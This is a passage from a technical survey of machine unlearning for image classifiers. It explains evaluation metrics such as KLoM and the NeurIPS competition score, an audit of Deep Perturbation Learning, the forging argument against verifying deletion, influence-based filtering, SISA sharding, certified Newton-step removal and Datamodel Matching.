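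KLoM also depends on the spread of the margins. If the unlearned networks' margins average 2 but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, KLoM is 0.81. A random classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% clearly fails, because its margin is −2.2 on every photograph, far from 2 and with no spread.

With only 100 networks on each side, the score is approximate. Some bins will be empty by chance, so the evaluator gives each empty bin a tiny share of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12. The evaluator also cuts off margins below −100 and above 100. The bins have to fit the range the margins cover. If 20 equal bins spanned −100 to 100, each would be 10 wide, so margins of 2 and 6 would land in the same bin.

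Chance differences also keep the score slightly above zero even when unlearning is perfect. The evaluator can measure this effect by comparing two separate batches of retrained networks. The score without any unlearning is another useful reference, since Georgiev and colleagues found that several established methods often did worse overall than leaving the network alone.

They compute KLoM on forgotten, retained and validation photographs, and report the 95th percentile in each group so that a good average can't hide a few bad failures. KLoM covers only the inputs in the test, so a developer removing a backdoor would need to add images with the trigger. The margin also combines all the wrong classes, so it doesn't change if a network starts misclassifying a truck as a dog instead of a cat. Since KLoM describes 100 networks together, the one the developer releases could still be unusual.

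### The NeurIPS competition and the public benchmark

A 2023 NeurIPS competition on unlearning had 1,121 teams. They worked on a classifier that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, and had to make it forget some of those people in about 20% of the time retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring, which estimates the ε of (ε, δ)-approximate unlearning separately for each forgotten photograph.

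The organisers took one photograph and recorded the confidence of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained networks in the correct answer. They then tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart, such as "above this threshold means unlearned". Let *a* be the share of unlearned networks that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and *b* the share of retrained networks that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The estimate of ε is the larger of

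ln((1 − δ − *a*) / *b*) and ln((1 − δ − *b*) / *a*),

and the organisers kept the highest estimate from any rule. If δ is negligible and the best rule is wrong 10% of the time about each group, ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If it is wrong 40% of the time, ε is about 0.4.

A photograph earned half as many points each time ε passed another multiple of 0.5, so one with an ε of 2.2 counted a sixteenth as much as one with 0.4. The final score was the average number of points multiplied by two ratios, the unlearned networks' accuracy divided by the retrained networks' accuracy on the retain set, and the same ratio on the test set. These ratios penalised methods that forgot by damaging the network. The method that scored highest on forgetting alone zeroed 99% of the weights before repairing the network, and its score fell more than any other method's when the organisers included accuracy.

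The organisers also found that the gap in forget accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models was a poor substitute for this score, because several methods with similar gaps had very different scores. Continued training did badly by both measures, with a forget accuracy of 93.6% against 85.6% for retraining.

Several leading entries beat established methods, including SCRUB. The comparison somewhat favoured the entries, because the teams had designed them for this score.

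During the contest, all 512 unlearned networks came from a single original network. In a later analysis, the organisers trained new originals each time, with 1,024 networks of each kind and 20 repeats. The ranking changed little, except that the cheaper version had underrated one entry that used very little randomness. The costs were very different:

| Test | Networks trained from scratch | Unlearning runs per method |
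|---|---|---|
| KLoM, for one forget set (Georgiev and colleagues) | 200 | 100 |
| U-LiRA (Hayes and colleagues) | 256 | 10,240 |
| Competition, during the contest (Triantafillou and colleagues) | 513 | 512 |
| Competition, full later analysis (Triantafillou and colleagues) | 40,960 | 20,480 |

KLoM now takes much less computation because Rinberg and colleagues have published the trained networks. Researchers testing a new method only have to run the unlearning. The benchmark includes more than 100 networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 and ten forget sets, each with more than 100 retrained networks. It also covers three forget sets from Living-17, a set of animal photographs. Rinberg and colleagues tried between 2 and 100 networks on each side of the comparison and concluded that 100 give a reliable score.

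A company with its own data can't use those retrained networks. As Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, if it has to retrain 100 networks to check one removal, it might as well release one of them and skip the unlearning. An unlearning method saves work only if a developer can test it on a few forget sets and then trust it on new ones, so the evaluation has to include forget sets like those the developer expects to receive.

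### Wu and colleagues' test of Deep Perturbation Learning

Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL) is a 2023 method that uses influence functions to choose small changes to training images and labels that make ordinary training work better. Wu and colleagues adapted it for deletion by estimating how the weights should change when the forget set is removed, then altering images so that a short round of further training would move the weights that way.

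DPL could help with deletion in three ways. It could do the deleting itself, it could protect accuracy while another method did the deleting, or it could give AMUN a faster start. Wu and colleagues tested these separately, because earlier work had used evidence for the weaker claims to support the claim that DPL can delete. They fixed the criteria for each before comparing the final results. To pass as a deletion method, DPL had to:

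- move the network's behaviour on the forget set towards that of retraining;
- keep retain accuracy at 99% or more and test accuracy at 93.5% or more;
- affect the forget set more than the retain set;
- end closer to retraining than AMUN did.

An audit of the code then revealed two faults. The public program calculated the changes to each image after randomly cropping, flipping and rescaling it, but applied them to the original image, so a change meant for a dog's ear could land on the background. The program's changes to the labels were also so small that rounding erased them. The network had changed in an earlier test of label changes alone, but the labels had stayed the same, so the ordinary training during that test must have changed the network.

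Wu and colleagues corrected the image changes, switched off the label changes in the later tests, and tried several settings with the first random seed. They picked the best result after seeing all of them, and it was still poor. The network still classified 100% of the forgotten photographs correctly, against 94.58% for retraining with the same seed. Its average gap from retraining was 4.37, compared with 3.94 for AMUN and 1.75 for SalUn. Its test accuracy was 94.53%, slightly better than retraining, so a developer who checked only test accuracy would have missed the problem.

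They next froze the settings and ran three seeds, comparing each network with one retrained from the same seed on the same retain set. The control used the same further training without DPL's changes to the images. DPL failed the deletion test with all three seeds. Compared with the control, it made the average gap worse by 0.063 and 0.033 with two seeds and better by 0.011 with the third, where it also lowered test accuracy by a third of a point. That improvement means little because the retrained networks had an average gap of 0.13.

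DPL did little better in its other uses. When used to protect accuracy, it passed with one seed out of three. With another seed, it raised both retain and test accuracy by almost 1.4 points but moved the network further from retraining, and the goal is to match retraining rather than to raise accuracy. When used as a starting point for AMUN, it never beat both of the simple alternatives, and computing the directions added 47 to 63 seconds.

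In a check on a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, a coding error greatly changed the measured accuracy. The original network was trained on images with rescaled colours, but the public evaluation code left out the rescaling, which cut the network's accuracy from 57.6% to 12.3%. Restoring the rescaling when running AMUN raised test accuracy from 26.6% to 55.6%, a larger gap than most of those between methods. Wu and colleagues call the deletion test on this dataset inconclusive.

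The CIFAR-10 experiment is convincing evidence that DPL fails as the public code computes it, but weak evidence against influence functions. The code must solve an equation involving the Hessian, and its solution had a relative error of 0.985, when an answer of zero would have an error of 1. With four times as many steps, the error was still 0.980, and the resulting image changes pointed in a very different direction. An accurate solution might do better. The experiment also tested only random deletions of 10% of the data, and used three seeds, which are too few to detect a small benefit.

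### Why matching outputs doesn't prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove deletion by examining a network's weights, because training with and without the data can lead to the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues start from the fact that training averages gradients over a batch. If a batch contains one photograph with a gradient of 3 and another with a gradient of 1, the average is 2. Two other photographs with gradients of 2 would move the weights by exactly the same amount. In a real network, the gradients have millions of entries, so the match is only approximate. But a dishonest developer could go through the training record, find every batch that contains the deleted photograph, and look for a substitute with almost the same average gradient. The new record would show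 how to reach practically the same weights without the photograph. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and found it possible for standard networks and datasets.

The developer could then leave the network unchanged and claim to have unlearned the photograph, and even the training record couldn't disprove the claim. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer can only offer evidence of having run a suitable one. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a program ran as stated.

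Forgery is a strong objection to any test of whether retraining *could* have produced the weights. It has less force against definitions based on distributions, which depend on how *often* retraining would produce them. A forger selects substitute batches to reach a particular result, whereas real retraining draws its batches at random. KLoM and the competition's score compare many runs, so they test a removal procedure, but they can't show that a developer used it on the network a customer receives.

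These tests also examine only outputs. Georgiev and colleagues describe a method that leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the forget set's estimated contribution from each output. It does well on KLoM even though it keeps the original network, and they note that privacy may require deleting that network. In the poisoning experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues found traces of removed data in the gradients of networks that had passed a test using a standard membership inference attack.

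*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that outsiders generally can't check whether a model meets a definition of unlearning based on retraining. It instead proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the data to be removed. The method must also keep the network useful, since a random classifier would pass the independence test.

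### A checklist for testing a removal

1. Write down the target behaviour, the test inputs and the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. To test the choice of points, retrain several times without them, several times without equally many random points from the same class, and several times on all the data.
3. To test the unlearning method, give each unlearned network a retrained partner with the same seed and the same retain set. Repeat with new seeds and new forget sets, using more repeats for small ones.
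4. Include an untouched network and simple continued training as controls.
5. Report forget, retain and test accuracy as differences from retraining.
6. Compare margins input by input on forgotten, retained and test data, and on inputs that show the original fault. Use about 100 networks on each side if possible, and report the worst cases as well as the average.
7. If privacy is the purpose, run an attack with a separate rule for each point, report accuracy beside it, and check whether the retained points have become more exposed.
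8. Check in the code that the images go through the same processing at every stage, and that the intended changes actually reach the network.
9. Count all the computing time, including the time spent on attribution scores.
10. Keep a record of the procedure that an outsider can check, and don't describe matching outputs as proof of erasure.

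## Using scores when the points to delete are already named

When patients ask a hospital to delete 500 scans, their requests already specify the forget set. Attribution scores can still help the developer decide whether all 500 scans need to be unlearned, predict how hard they will be to remove, and build difficult forget sets for testing an unlearning method before requests arrive.

### Skipping the points that matter least

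Kleiman and colleagues suggest that some of the named points need no unlearning. If a training point has little influence, a model retrained without it would behave almost the same, so the existing model may already be close enough. Their procedure scores every training point, drops the lowest-scoring ones from the forget set, and runs an ordinary unlearning method on the rest. Many unlearning methods also train further on the retain set, so the procedure can drop low-scoring points from that set too.

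An error bound supports the use of estimated scores. Suppose the forget set *S* contains |*S*| of the *n* training points. The sum of their scores estimates how much the average test loss would change without *S*, with an error of at most *C*(|*S*|/*n*)² for some constant *C*. The true change is usually of order |*S*|/*n*, so shrinking the forget set from 1% of the data to 0.1% makes the change about ten times smaller and the error bound a hundred times smaller.

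Like influence functions themselves, the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and fully trained weights, so it usually doesn't apply to deep networks. It also assumes that the curvature never gets close to zero, and that there are limits on the size of each point's gradient and on how quickly the curvature can change. The constant *C* depends on quantities that nobody knows for a real network. Kleiman and colleagues accept that the estimate's accuracy has to be checked in each application.

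They compared three scores:

- **Hessian:** influence functions, computed as Koh and Liang did.
- **LESS:** a method for choosing fine-tuning data for language models, which compares compressed gradients.
- **Lowest Gradients:** a rule that picks points whose gradients are close to zero early in training and stay there. It costs almost nothing if the developer records gradients during training.

For the first two, they calculated both self-influence and test influence, which is a point's average effect on a sample of test inputs. They then removed the lowest-scoring points, retrained, and checked whether the new model still got those points right. Self-influence with LESS worked best, finding about 5,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 and 8,000 examples in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, that the retrained model handled almost as well as before. Lowest Gradients did better than either version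 of test influence.

The scores often disagreed about which points were unimportant. In CIFAR-100, the 14,000 photographs with the lowest Hessian scores and the 14,000 with the lowest LESS scores had about 4,900 in common. Two random lists of that length would share about 3,900.

### Where the savings come from

Kleiman and colleagues combined the filter with the top three entries from the NeurIPS competition. The table shows unlearning time, excluding the time needed to compute the scores.

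| Dataset and competition entry | Points skipped | Full time | Reduced time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 60% of forget set | 60.7 s | 53.6 s | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, first place | 60% of forget set, 50% of retain set | 60.7 s | 29.6 s | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, second place | 60% of forget set | 24.0 s | 21.6 s | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, second place | 60% of forget set, 50% of retain set | 24.0 s | 11.6 s | 52% |
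| CIFAR-10, third place | 50% of retain set | 212.3 s | 110.4 s | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST, first place | 17% of forget set | 1,086 s | 1,053 s | 3% |
| Yahoo Answers (text), first place | 7% of forget set | 2,474 s | 2,420 s | 2% |

Skipping part of the forget set changed accuracy little. With the first-place entry on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forget set was 93.0% after unlearning the whole set and 92.4% after skipping 60% of it. Accuracy on the retained data stayed above 97% with all three entries.

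Most of the reduction of about 50% in running time comes from using less of the retain set. With the first-place entry, skipping 60% of the forget set saved 7 seconds, and halving the retain set saved another 24 seconds. The larger saving is little evidence about whether named points need unlearning, since any method that trains on the retain set runs faster with half the data.

Computing the scores can take far longer than the time they save. Hessian test influence for CIFAR-10 took over seven hours to compute on one H100 GPU. At 31 seconds saved per run, the developer would need about 820 unlearning runs to recover that time, or about 3,600 if they filtered only the forget set. Lowest Gradients would avoid this computation, but the unlearning tests used the Hessian scores.

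### Why low influence doesn't mean no trace

Test influence can be zero for a point that the model has memorized completely. Suppose a hospital's classifier is *f*(*x*, *u*) = θ*x* + φ*u*, where *u* is 1 for patients with a rare condition and 0 otherwise. Only one training patient has the condition, with *x* = 0 and the label +1, so least-squares training sets φ to 1. If no test patient has the condition, deleting this patient changes no test prediction, and the filter would skip the record. But φ would still store the patient's label, and anyone who enters *x* = 0 and *u* = 1 could read it from the output.

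Self-influence would be high for this patient, because the prediction for them depends entirely on their own record. That makes it the safer score for deletion requests. But the unlearning tests ranked points by test influence, which can also be low because effects cancel out.

Even when a model retrained without a skipped photograph classifies it correctly, the original model may be much more confident about it, which could reveal that the photograph was in the training data. Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are also a problem. If one person asks a company to delete twenty similar photographs, the filter might skip them all because each has a low score.

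To check privacy, they ran six membership inference attacks based on different features of the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, most did no better than guessing, with or without skipping. The exception was a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which combined all the features. It distinguished forgotten photographs from test photographs with 96.4% accuracy after full unlearning with the first-place entry, and 96.0% after skipping 60% of the forget set. Full unlearning therefore failed this test, and skipping made no difference. The cause is unclear because there is no result for a retrained network. The network may have kept traces of the forgotten photographs, or the code may have prepared the two groups differently.

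The competition's score didn't show a clear difference either, at 0.0191 for full unlearning and 0.0213 after skipping 60%. But this test used 20 pairs of networks instead of the competition's 512, so an attack's error rates could only change in steps of 5%, and small differences would be easy to miss.

These tests give some evidence that skipping doesn't make the average forgotten point much easier to identify. Running U-LiRA on only the skipped points would better show whether any of them are exposed. Where the right to erasure applies to the model, it covers every named person, however little their data affected other people's predictions.

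### Filtering by similarity

*FUNU* (Li, Ye and Hu, 2025) skips unlearning a named point if the retain set contains more than a required number of close neighbours of the same class. It measures closeness using the trained network's internal features. To set the thresholds, it trains a second network for a single pass over the data and measures how similar the points that network already classifies correctly are to one another.

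This filter handles duplicates better than individual influence scores do because it counts only neighbours that will stay. If someone asks to delete all twenty photographs in a similar set, the filter doesn't count them as substitutes for one another. It did skip a smaller share of points when the request covered half of a class than when it covered random points.

For random requests, about 44% of the points still needed unlearning on average. Li, Ye and Hu combined the filter with SISA, which splits the data among several smaller models and retrains only the affected ones. This cut SISA's running time by 24%.

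The filter didn't always give a model close to the retrained one. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with the skipped points still in its data correctly classified 55.4% of the photographs named for deletion, compared with 44.3% after full retraining. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were almost equal.

The method also has a theoretical guarantee, but it assumes that the network's internal features would be the same with and without the skipped points, which is a large part of what needs proving. The guarantee's bound on KL divergence grows with the number of points skipped. With 50 points, a similarity threshold of 0.9 and favourable values for the other constants, the bound is about 45, which is too large to be useful.

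Kleiman and colleagues found that influence scores chose better points than their own similarity rule did. However, they removed 100 points from a training set of only 500, and their rule was simpler than the one in *FUNU*.

### What makes a request hard

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested whether self-influence predicts how well unlearning will work. They built three forget sets of 3,000 photographs each, with low, medium and high memorization scores. To score unlearning, they measured the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks on the forget, retain and test data, subtracted each gap from 1, and multiplied the three results. Gaps of 10, 2 and 3 percentage points give 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.86, while a perfect match gives 1.

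Most methods did worse as memorization increased. When memorization was low, even the untouched network scored well, because a retrained network would also classify those photographs correctly. Methods that train on false labels showed the opposite pattern, doing worst on photographs with low memorization scores, because they made the network misclassify photographs that a retrained network would get right.

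The second factor was entanglement, meaning how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the network's internal features. Every method did worse when entanglement was high, and methods that use false labels again did much worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching the network a wrong label for a photograph in the forget set also changes its predictions for similar photographs in the retain set.

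*Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some points take longer to unlearn. A point's "privacy loss", calculated from the size of its gradients during training, limits how much the distribution of trained models could differ with and without that point. If training adds random noise to each step, the number of further training steps needed to unlearn the point grows at most with the logarithm of its privacy loss, so doubling the loss adds at most a fixed number of steps.

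In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn, even with ordinary training. The points with the highest privacy losses also took longer to unlearn than points picked by three measures of difficulty that take less compute.

A low privacy loss would be a better reason to skip a point than low test influence, because it limits how much the whole distribution of models can change, not just a few predictions. But the guarantee covers one point at a time and requires noisy training. The bounds that Sepahvand and colleagues calculated for groups didn't distinguish between forget sets that clearly needed different amounts of work.

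Chang and Khanna (2026) find in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier, which seems to contradict these results. They analyse methods that raise the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. If the network relies on patterns the two sets share, the two updates largely cancel and the weights barely move. If it has memorized details of individual photographs, the updates cancel less and the weights can move away from the original solution. But Chang and Khanna count leaving the original solution as success, which doesn't guarantee that the network ends up close to a retrained one. A memorized point can therefore be easy to forget by their measure and still hard to remove correctly.

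### Splitting the request

Since different methods suit different points, Zhao and colleagues propose splitting the forget set by memorization score and unlearning the parts one after another. They tested this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 1,000 from each memorization level. The table gives their accuracy-based score, where 1 is a perfect match with retraining.

| Unlearning method | Whole set at once | Three random parts | Three parts by memorization |
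|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| Continued training with a penalty that favours zero weights | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| Lower retain loss and raise forget loss | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |
| A different method for each part | | | 0.965 |

Splitting at random made every method worse, so the gain came from grouping similar points. The best combination left the low-memorization photographs alone, used continued training for the middle group, and used SalUn for the highly memorized ones. This result somewhat overstates the benefit, because Zhao and colleagues chose the combination using earlier results on the same dataset. A real deletion request would also rarely contain equal numbers from all three groups.

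The order in which points are unlearned can also matter. When SalUn went from low to high memorization, its membership inference result differed from that of retraining by 0.031, compared with 0.221 in the opposite order. Three rounds of continued training also take about three times as long as one. Computing true memorization scores would take even more computation, but the network's average confidence in the correct label during training worked nearly as well and takes little computation to record.

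If most of the points in a request are highly memorized, the developer may do better to retrain. Zhao and colleagues suggest retraining for requests that no current method handles adequately.

### Searching for worst-case forget sets

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, search for the forget set that is hardest to erase. They train a network to do well on the retain set and badly on the current forget set, then change the forget set to include points that this network still classifies well. After about 20 rounds of these two steps, the points with the highest selection weights form the worst-case set.

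The name "worst-case" is misleading because the search mostly finds redundant points. When Fan and colleagues removed a worst-case 10% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the new networks classified all of the removed photographs correctly, compared with about 95% of them when the removed 10% was random. Test accuracy rose slightly. In a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, many of the selected photographs showed blonde women, a common and easily learned combination. The worst-case sets are therefore similar to the low-memorization sets that Zhao and colleagues found easy to unlearn.

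They are still a hard test for some methods. The next table shows the average gap from retraining, in percentage points, across the three accuracies and a membership inference attack.

| Unlearning method | Random 10% | Worst-case 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Random labels | 4.38 | 24.88 |

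SalUn was the best of these methods on random photographs but one of the two worst on the worst-case set. The attack classified 96% of the worst-case photographs as unseen by the network after SalUn, compared with none after retraining. A developer who treated a high figure as success would mistake this result for near-perfect unlearning. Training only the last layers did best on the worst-case set, probably because the retrained network was so similar to the original that a method could score well by changing very little.

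*MUBox* later concluded that every method it tested failed on worst-case forget sets. But retraining also gave forget accuracy 3 points higher on these sets than on an ordinary forget set, so high forget accuracy alone isn't evidence of failure. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) adds that a good method shouldn't damage the model when given any forget set, including a random one.

A developer testing an unlearning method for future deletion requests should therefore include redundant points, to detect whether it changes the network too much, and highly memorized points, to detect whether it changes the network too little. Privacy losses identify the highly memorized points better than the worst-case search does.

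## Deleting points without full retraining

A developer who can't retrain the whole classifier for each deletion can use a method that takes less compute. Sharded training gives exact unlearning, but the developer has to set it up before the first deletion request arrives. Certified removal gives an (ε, δ) guarantee for simple models, while most fine-tuning methods give no guarantee.

### Sharded training

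Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which limits how much of the system each training point can affect:

1. Split the training data at random into *S* shards, with each point in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate network on each shard, without sharing gradients between networks.
3. Train each network in stages. Start with one slice of its shard, save the weights, add the next slice, and continue until the network has seen the whole shard.
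4. To classify a new input, let all the networks vote, or average their probabilities.

To delete a photograph, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the weights saved just before training on its slice, and retrains that one network from there without the photograph. The other networks were never trained on the photograph, so they don't need to change. The final system has the same distribution as one trained with SISA without the photograph, so the unlearning is exact even for deep networks. But it is exact relative to a retrained group of small networks, which is usually less accurate than one network trained on the whole retain set.

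With 20 shards, deleting one point requires retraining on 5% of the data. Slicing reduces that retraining by up to a third on average. The saving is less than half because the later stages, which the developer usually has to repeat, train on more slices and take longer.

The savings shrink when the developer handles requests in batches. If *K* requests fall on random points, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

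1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*.

With 20 shards, handling 8 requests together means retraining on 34% of the data on average, rising to 64% for 20 requests and 95% for 60. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding has no benefit beyond about three requests per shard. Handling the 60 requests one at a time would be worse, since each would mean retraining on 5% of the data, which adds up to three full retrainings.

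SISA therefore suits a few scattered deletion requests. Deleting 500 photographs to repair a classifier, or removing a whole class, would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants of SISA for removing whole classes.

The table shows results with 20 shards and 50 slices. Top-5 accuracy is the share of examples whose true class is among the five that the classifier rates most probable.

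| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top-5) |

ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, so each of the 20 networks trains on only about 64 per class. Starting from a network that has already learned general features helps a lot. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. The guarantee then covers only the CIFAR-100 photographs, because deleting an ImageNet photograph would affect every shard.

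A developer who knows which people are most likely to ask for deletion can put their data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that these people may belong to groups the classifier already treats badly, and that grouping their data could make its predictions less fair.

### Certified removal: one Newton step

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, avoid retraining altogether for most deletions, but only for linear classifiers with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The training loss is a sum over *n* points plus a penalty on large weights:

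*L*(*w*) = Σᵢ ℓ(*w*, *z*ᵢ) + (λ*n*/2)‖*w*‖².

Let *w*\* be the trained weights and *z* the point to delete. The update follows in three steps:

1. Training has reached the minimum, so the gradient of *L* at *w*\* is zero.
2. Deleting *z* takes away its loss and its share of the penalty. Together these have the gradient Δ = ∇ℓ(*w*\*, *z*) + λ*w*\*, so the gradient of the remaining loss at *w*\* is 0 − Δ = −Δ.
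3. A Newton step moves to the minimum of a loss by subtracting the inverse Hessian times the gradient. With *H* as the Hessian of the remaining loss, the new weights are *w*\* − *H*⁻¹(−Δ) = *w*\* + *H*⁻¹Δ.

The plus sign often confuses people, because training subtracts gradients to lower the loss on each point. Removal adds the deleted point's gradient back, which lets its loss rise. *H* limits the step more in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the remaining data. A minus sign would make the classifier fit the deleted point even more closely.

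In the original three-point classifier, the gradient at the mislabelled point D is 3.238 (using half the squared error and no penalty). The influence function divides this by 21, the curvature from all three points, and predicts a change of 0.154. The Newton step divides it by 5, the curvature from A and B alone, and gives the true change of 0.648.

In logistic regression, unlike in least squares, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step only lands near the new minimum and leaves a small gradient, called the residual. Guo and colleagues prove that the residual's size is at most 4γ*C*²/(λ²(*n* − 1)), where *C* bounds the size of one point's gradient and γ bounds how fast the curvature can change. More data (larger *n*) and a stronger penalty (larger λ) both shrink this bound.

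### Why the method needs noise and convexity

Even a tiny error left by approximate removal can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. If the hospital classifier from the previous section is trained with a small penalty on large weights, retraining it without the one patient who has the rare condition would set the weight φ to exactly 0. An approximate removal that left φ at 0.001 would reveal that such a patient had been in the data.

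Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random term *b* · *w* to the loss during the original training. They draw each entry of the noise vector *b* from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a later removal leaves a residual *u*, the resulting weights are exactly those that retraining with the noise *b* − *u* would have produced. When *u* is small compared with σ, *b* and *b* − *u* are almost equally likely, so someone who sees the weights can hardly tell removal from retraining.

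Each deletion uses up part of a budget of σε/*c*, where *c* = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). For σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 2.28. The program adds up the bounds on the residuals and retrains from scratch, with new noise, when the total would exceed the budget. If each deletion adds 0.01 to the total, the developer can make 228 deletions between retrainings. Deleting *m* points in one step is faster, but the worst-case bound grows with *m*² instead of *m* because the program computes the Hessian only once.

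The guarantee needs convexity because a convex loss with this penalty has a single minimum for each draw of the noise, so a small gradient means that the weights are close to the retrained ones. A neural network's loss has many local minima. A deleted photograph may have led training to one of them, while retraining without it would have ended at another. A Newton step could reach the first minimum, where the gradient is zero, and still be far from any model that retraining would produce. The penalty also keeps the curvature positive in every direction, which avoids the problems that flat and downward-curving directions cause when inverting a neural network's Hessian.

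Many image classifiers consist of a linear layer on top of a network pretrained on public images, and certified removal works for that layer. For a million photographs of scenes, removal took 0.48 seconds and retraining the layer took 124 seconds. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. If the underlying network was also trained on private photographs, it needs its own guarantee. Guo and colleagues trained such a network with differential privacy on house numbers and reached 71.2% accuracy at an ε of about 0.1, compared with 22.7% when they trained the whole classifier with differential privacy.

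The theory is less settled for models with about as many weights as training points. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) conclude that a single Newton step is unreliable even for one deletion, because the noise needed to hide the residual makes predictions worse. They find that two steps are enough when the number of deletions stays small. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) argues that one noisy step is enough under a different definition of certified removal, and attributes the disagreement to the definition that Zou and colleagues used. A developer can avoid the question by taking the second step, which usually takes little extra compute for a linear layer.

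### Fine-tuning without a target

Neither guarantee is available to a developer who trained one deep network in the ordinary way. The usual approach is to raise the network's loss on the forget set while preserving its other predictions. Gradient ascent only raises that loss, while SCRUB also keeps the network's predictions on the retain set close to the originals.

Neither method has a separate stopping point for each photograph. Suppose a network has a margin of 6 on two photographs of horses, and retraining without them would give margins of 5 and 0. A method that lowers both margins to 3 lowers the first too much and the second too little. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. When they followed individual CIFAR-10 photographs through a SCRUB run, the outputs for many in the forget set came close to their retrained values and then moved away. Different photographs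 came closest at different times, so no single stopping time suited them all.

The retain set has the same problem. If a retained photograph resembles several deleted ones, retraining without them would make the network less confident about it too, but SCRUB trains the network to keep its prediction for that photograph unchanged.

Continued training on the retain set alone can't overshoot in this way, but it may barely change the network. Georgiev and colleagues show why with a linear regression that has 400 weights and 100 training points, five of which they delete. Less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights lies in directions that the retained points affect. Only the penalty on large weights acts in the other directions, where it slowly shrinks whatever the deleted points left behind.

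### Datamodel Matching

Georgiev and colleagues first asked what a developer could do with the retrained network's outputs but not its weights. Their answer, Oracle Matching, trains the existing network to copy those outputs:

1. Take the whole forget set and a random sample of the retain set.
2. For each photograph, compute the squared difference between the existing network's logits and the retrained network's logits.
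3. Adjust the weights to reduce this difference.
4. Draw a new sample from the retain set and repeat for a few passes.

Each photograph now has its own target. If a logit falls below its target, the squared difference grows and the next step pushes the logit back up, so training for too long is much less risky.

When given the outputs of networks that had actually been retrained, Oracle Matching closely matched those networks using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. A network trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Training Oracle Matching on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, about 4% of the data, was enough to bring its outputs on most other retained photographs close to those of the retrained networks.

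Of course, a developer who had the retrained network wouldn't need to copy it. Datamodel Matching (DMM) replaces its outputs with predictions from datamodels. Since a linear datamodel adds up the coefficients of the training points, removing the forget set subtracts its coefficients. Georgiev and colleagues replace the rest of the prediction with the existing network's actual output, which gives

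target for *x* = current output on *x* − sum of the forget set's coefficients for *x*.

Suppose that the network has a margin of 5.0 on a deleted photograph. The photograph's own coefficient is 1.5, a similar deleted photograph has 0.4, and a third, which was slightly harmful, has −0.1. These add up to 1.8, so the target is 5.0 − 1.8 = 3.2. Fine-tuning then lowers the margin to 3.2 and holds it there. (The actual algorithm does this separately for the logit of each class.)

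The full procedure is:

1. Draw one random sample from the retain set and add the forget set.
2. For every photograph in this collection, compute the target logits by subtracting the forget set's coefficients.
3. Fine-tune the network to minimise the squared difference from these targets.

Unlike Oracle Matching, DMM uses the same sample throughout, because each additional photograph needs its own datamodel. Stopping after the second step gives DM-Direct, which corrects the model's outputs without changing its weights. DM-Direct needs a new datamodel for every input a customer submits.

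### Results on CIFAR-10 and Living-17

Georgiev and colleagues tested DMM on nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17. Some were random and others consisted of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. They used KLoM to compare the unlearned networks with retrained ones. On both datasets, DMM beat the earlier fine-tuning methods and came close to retraining with a small fraction of the computation, excluding what the datamodels required. The match was worst for a small share of the retained photographs. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undoes some of the overfitting to those photographs, which retraining would have reproduced.

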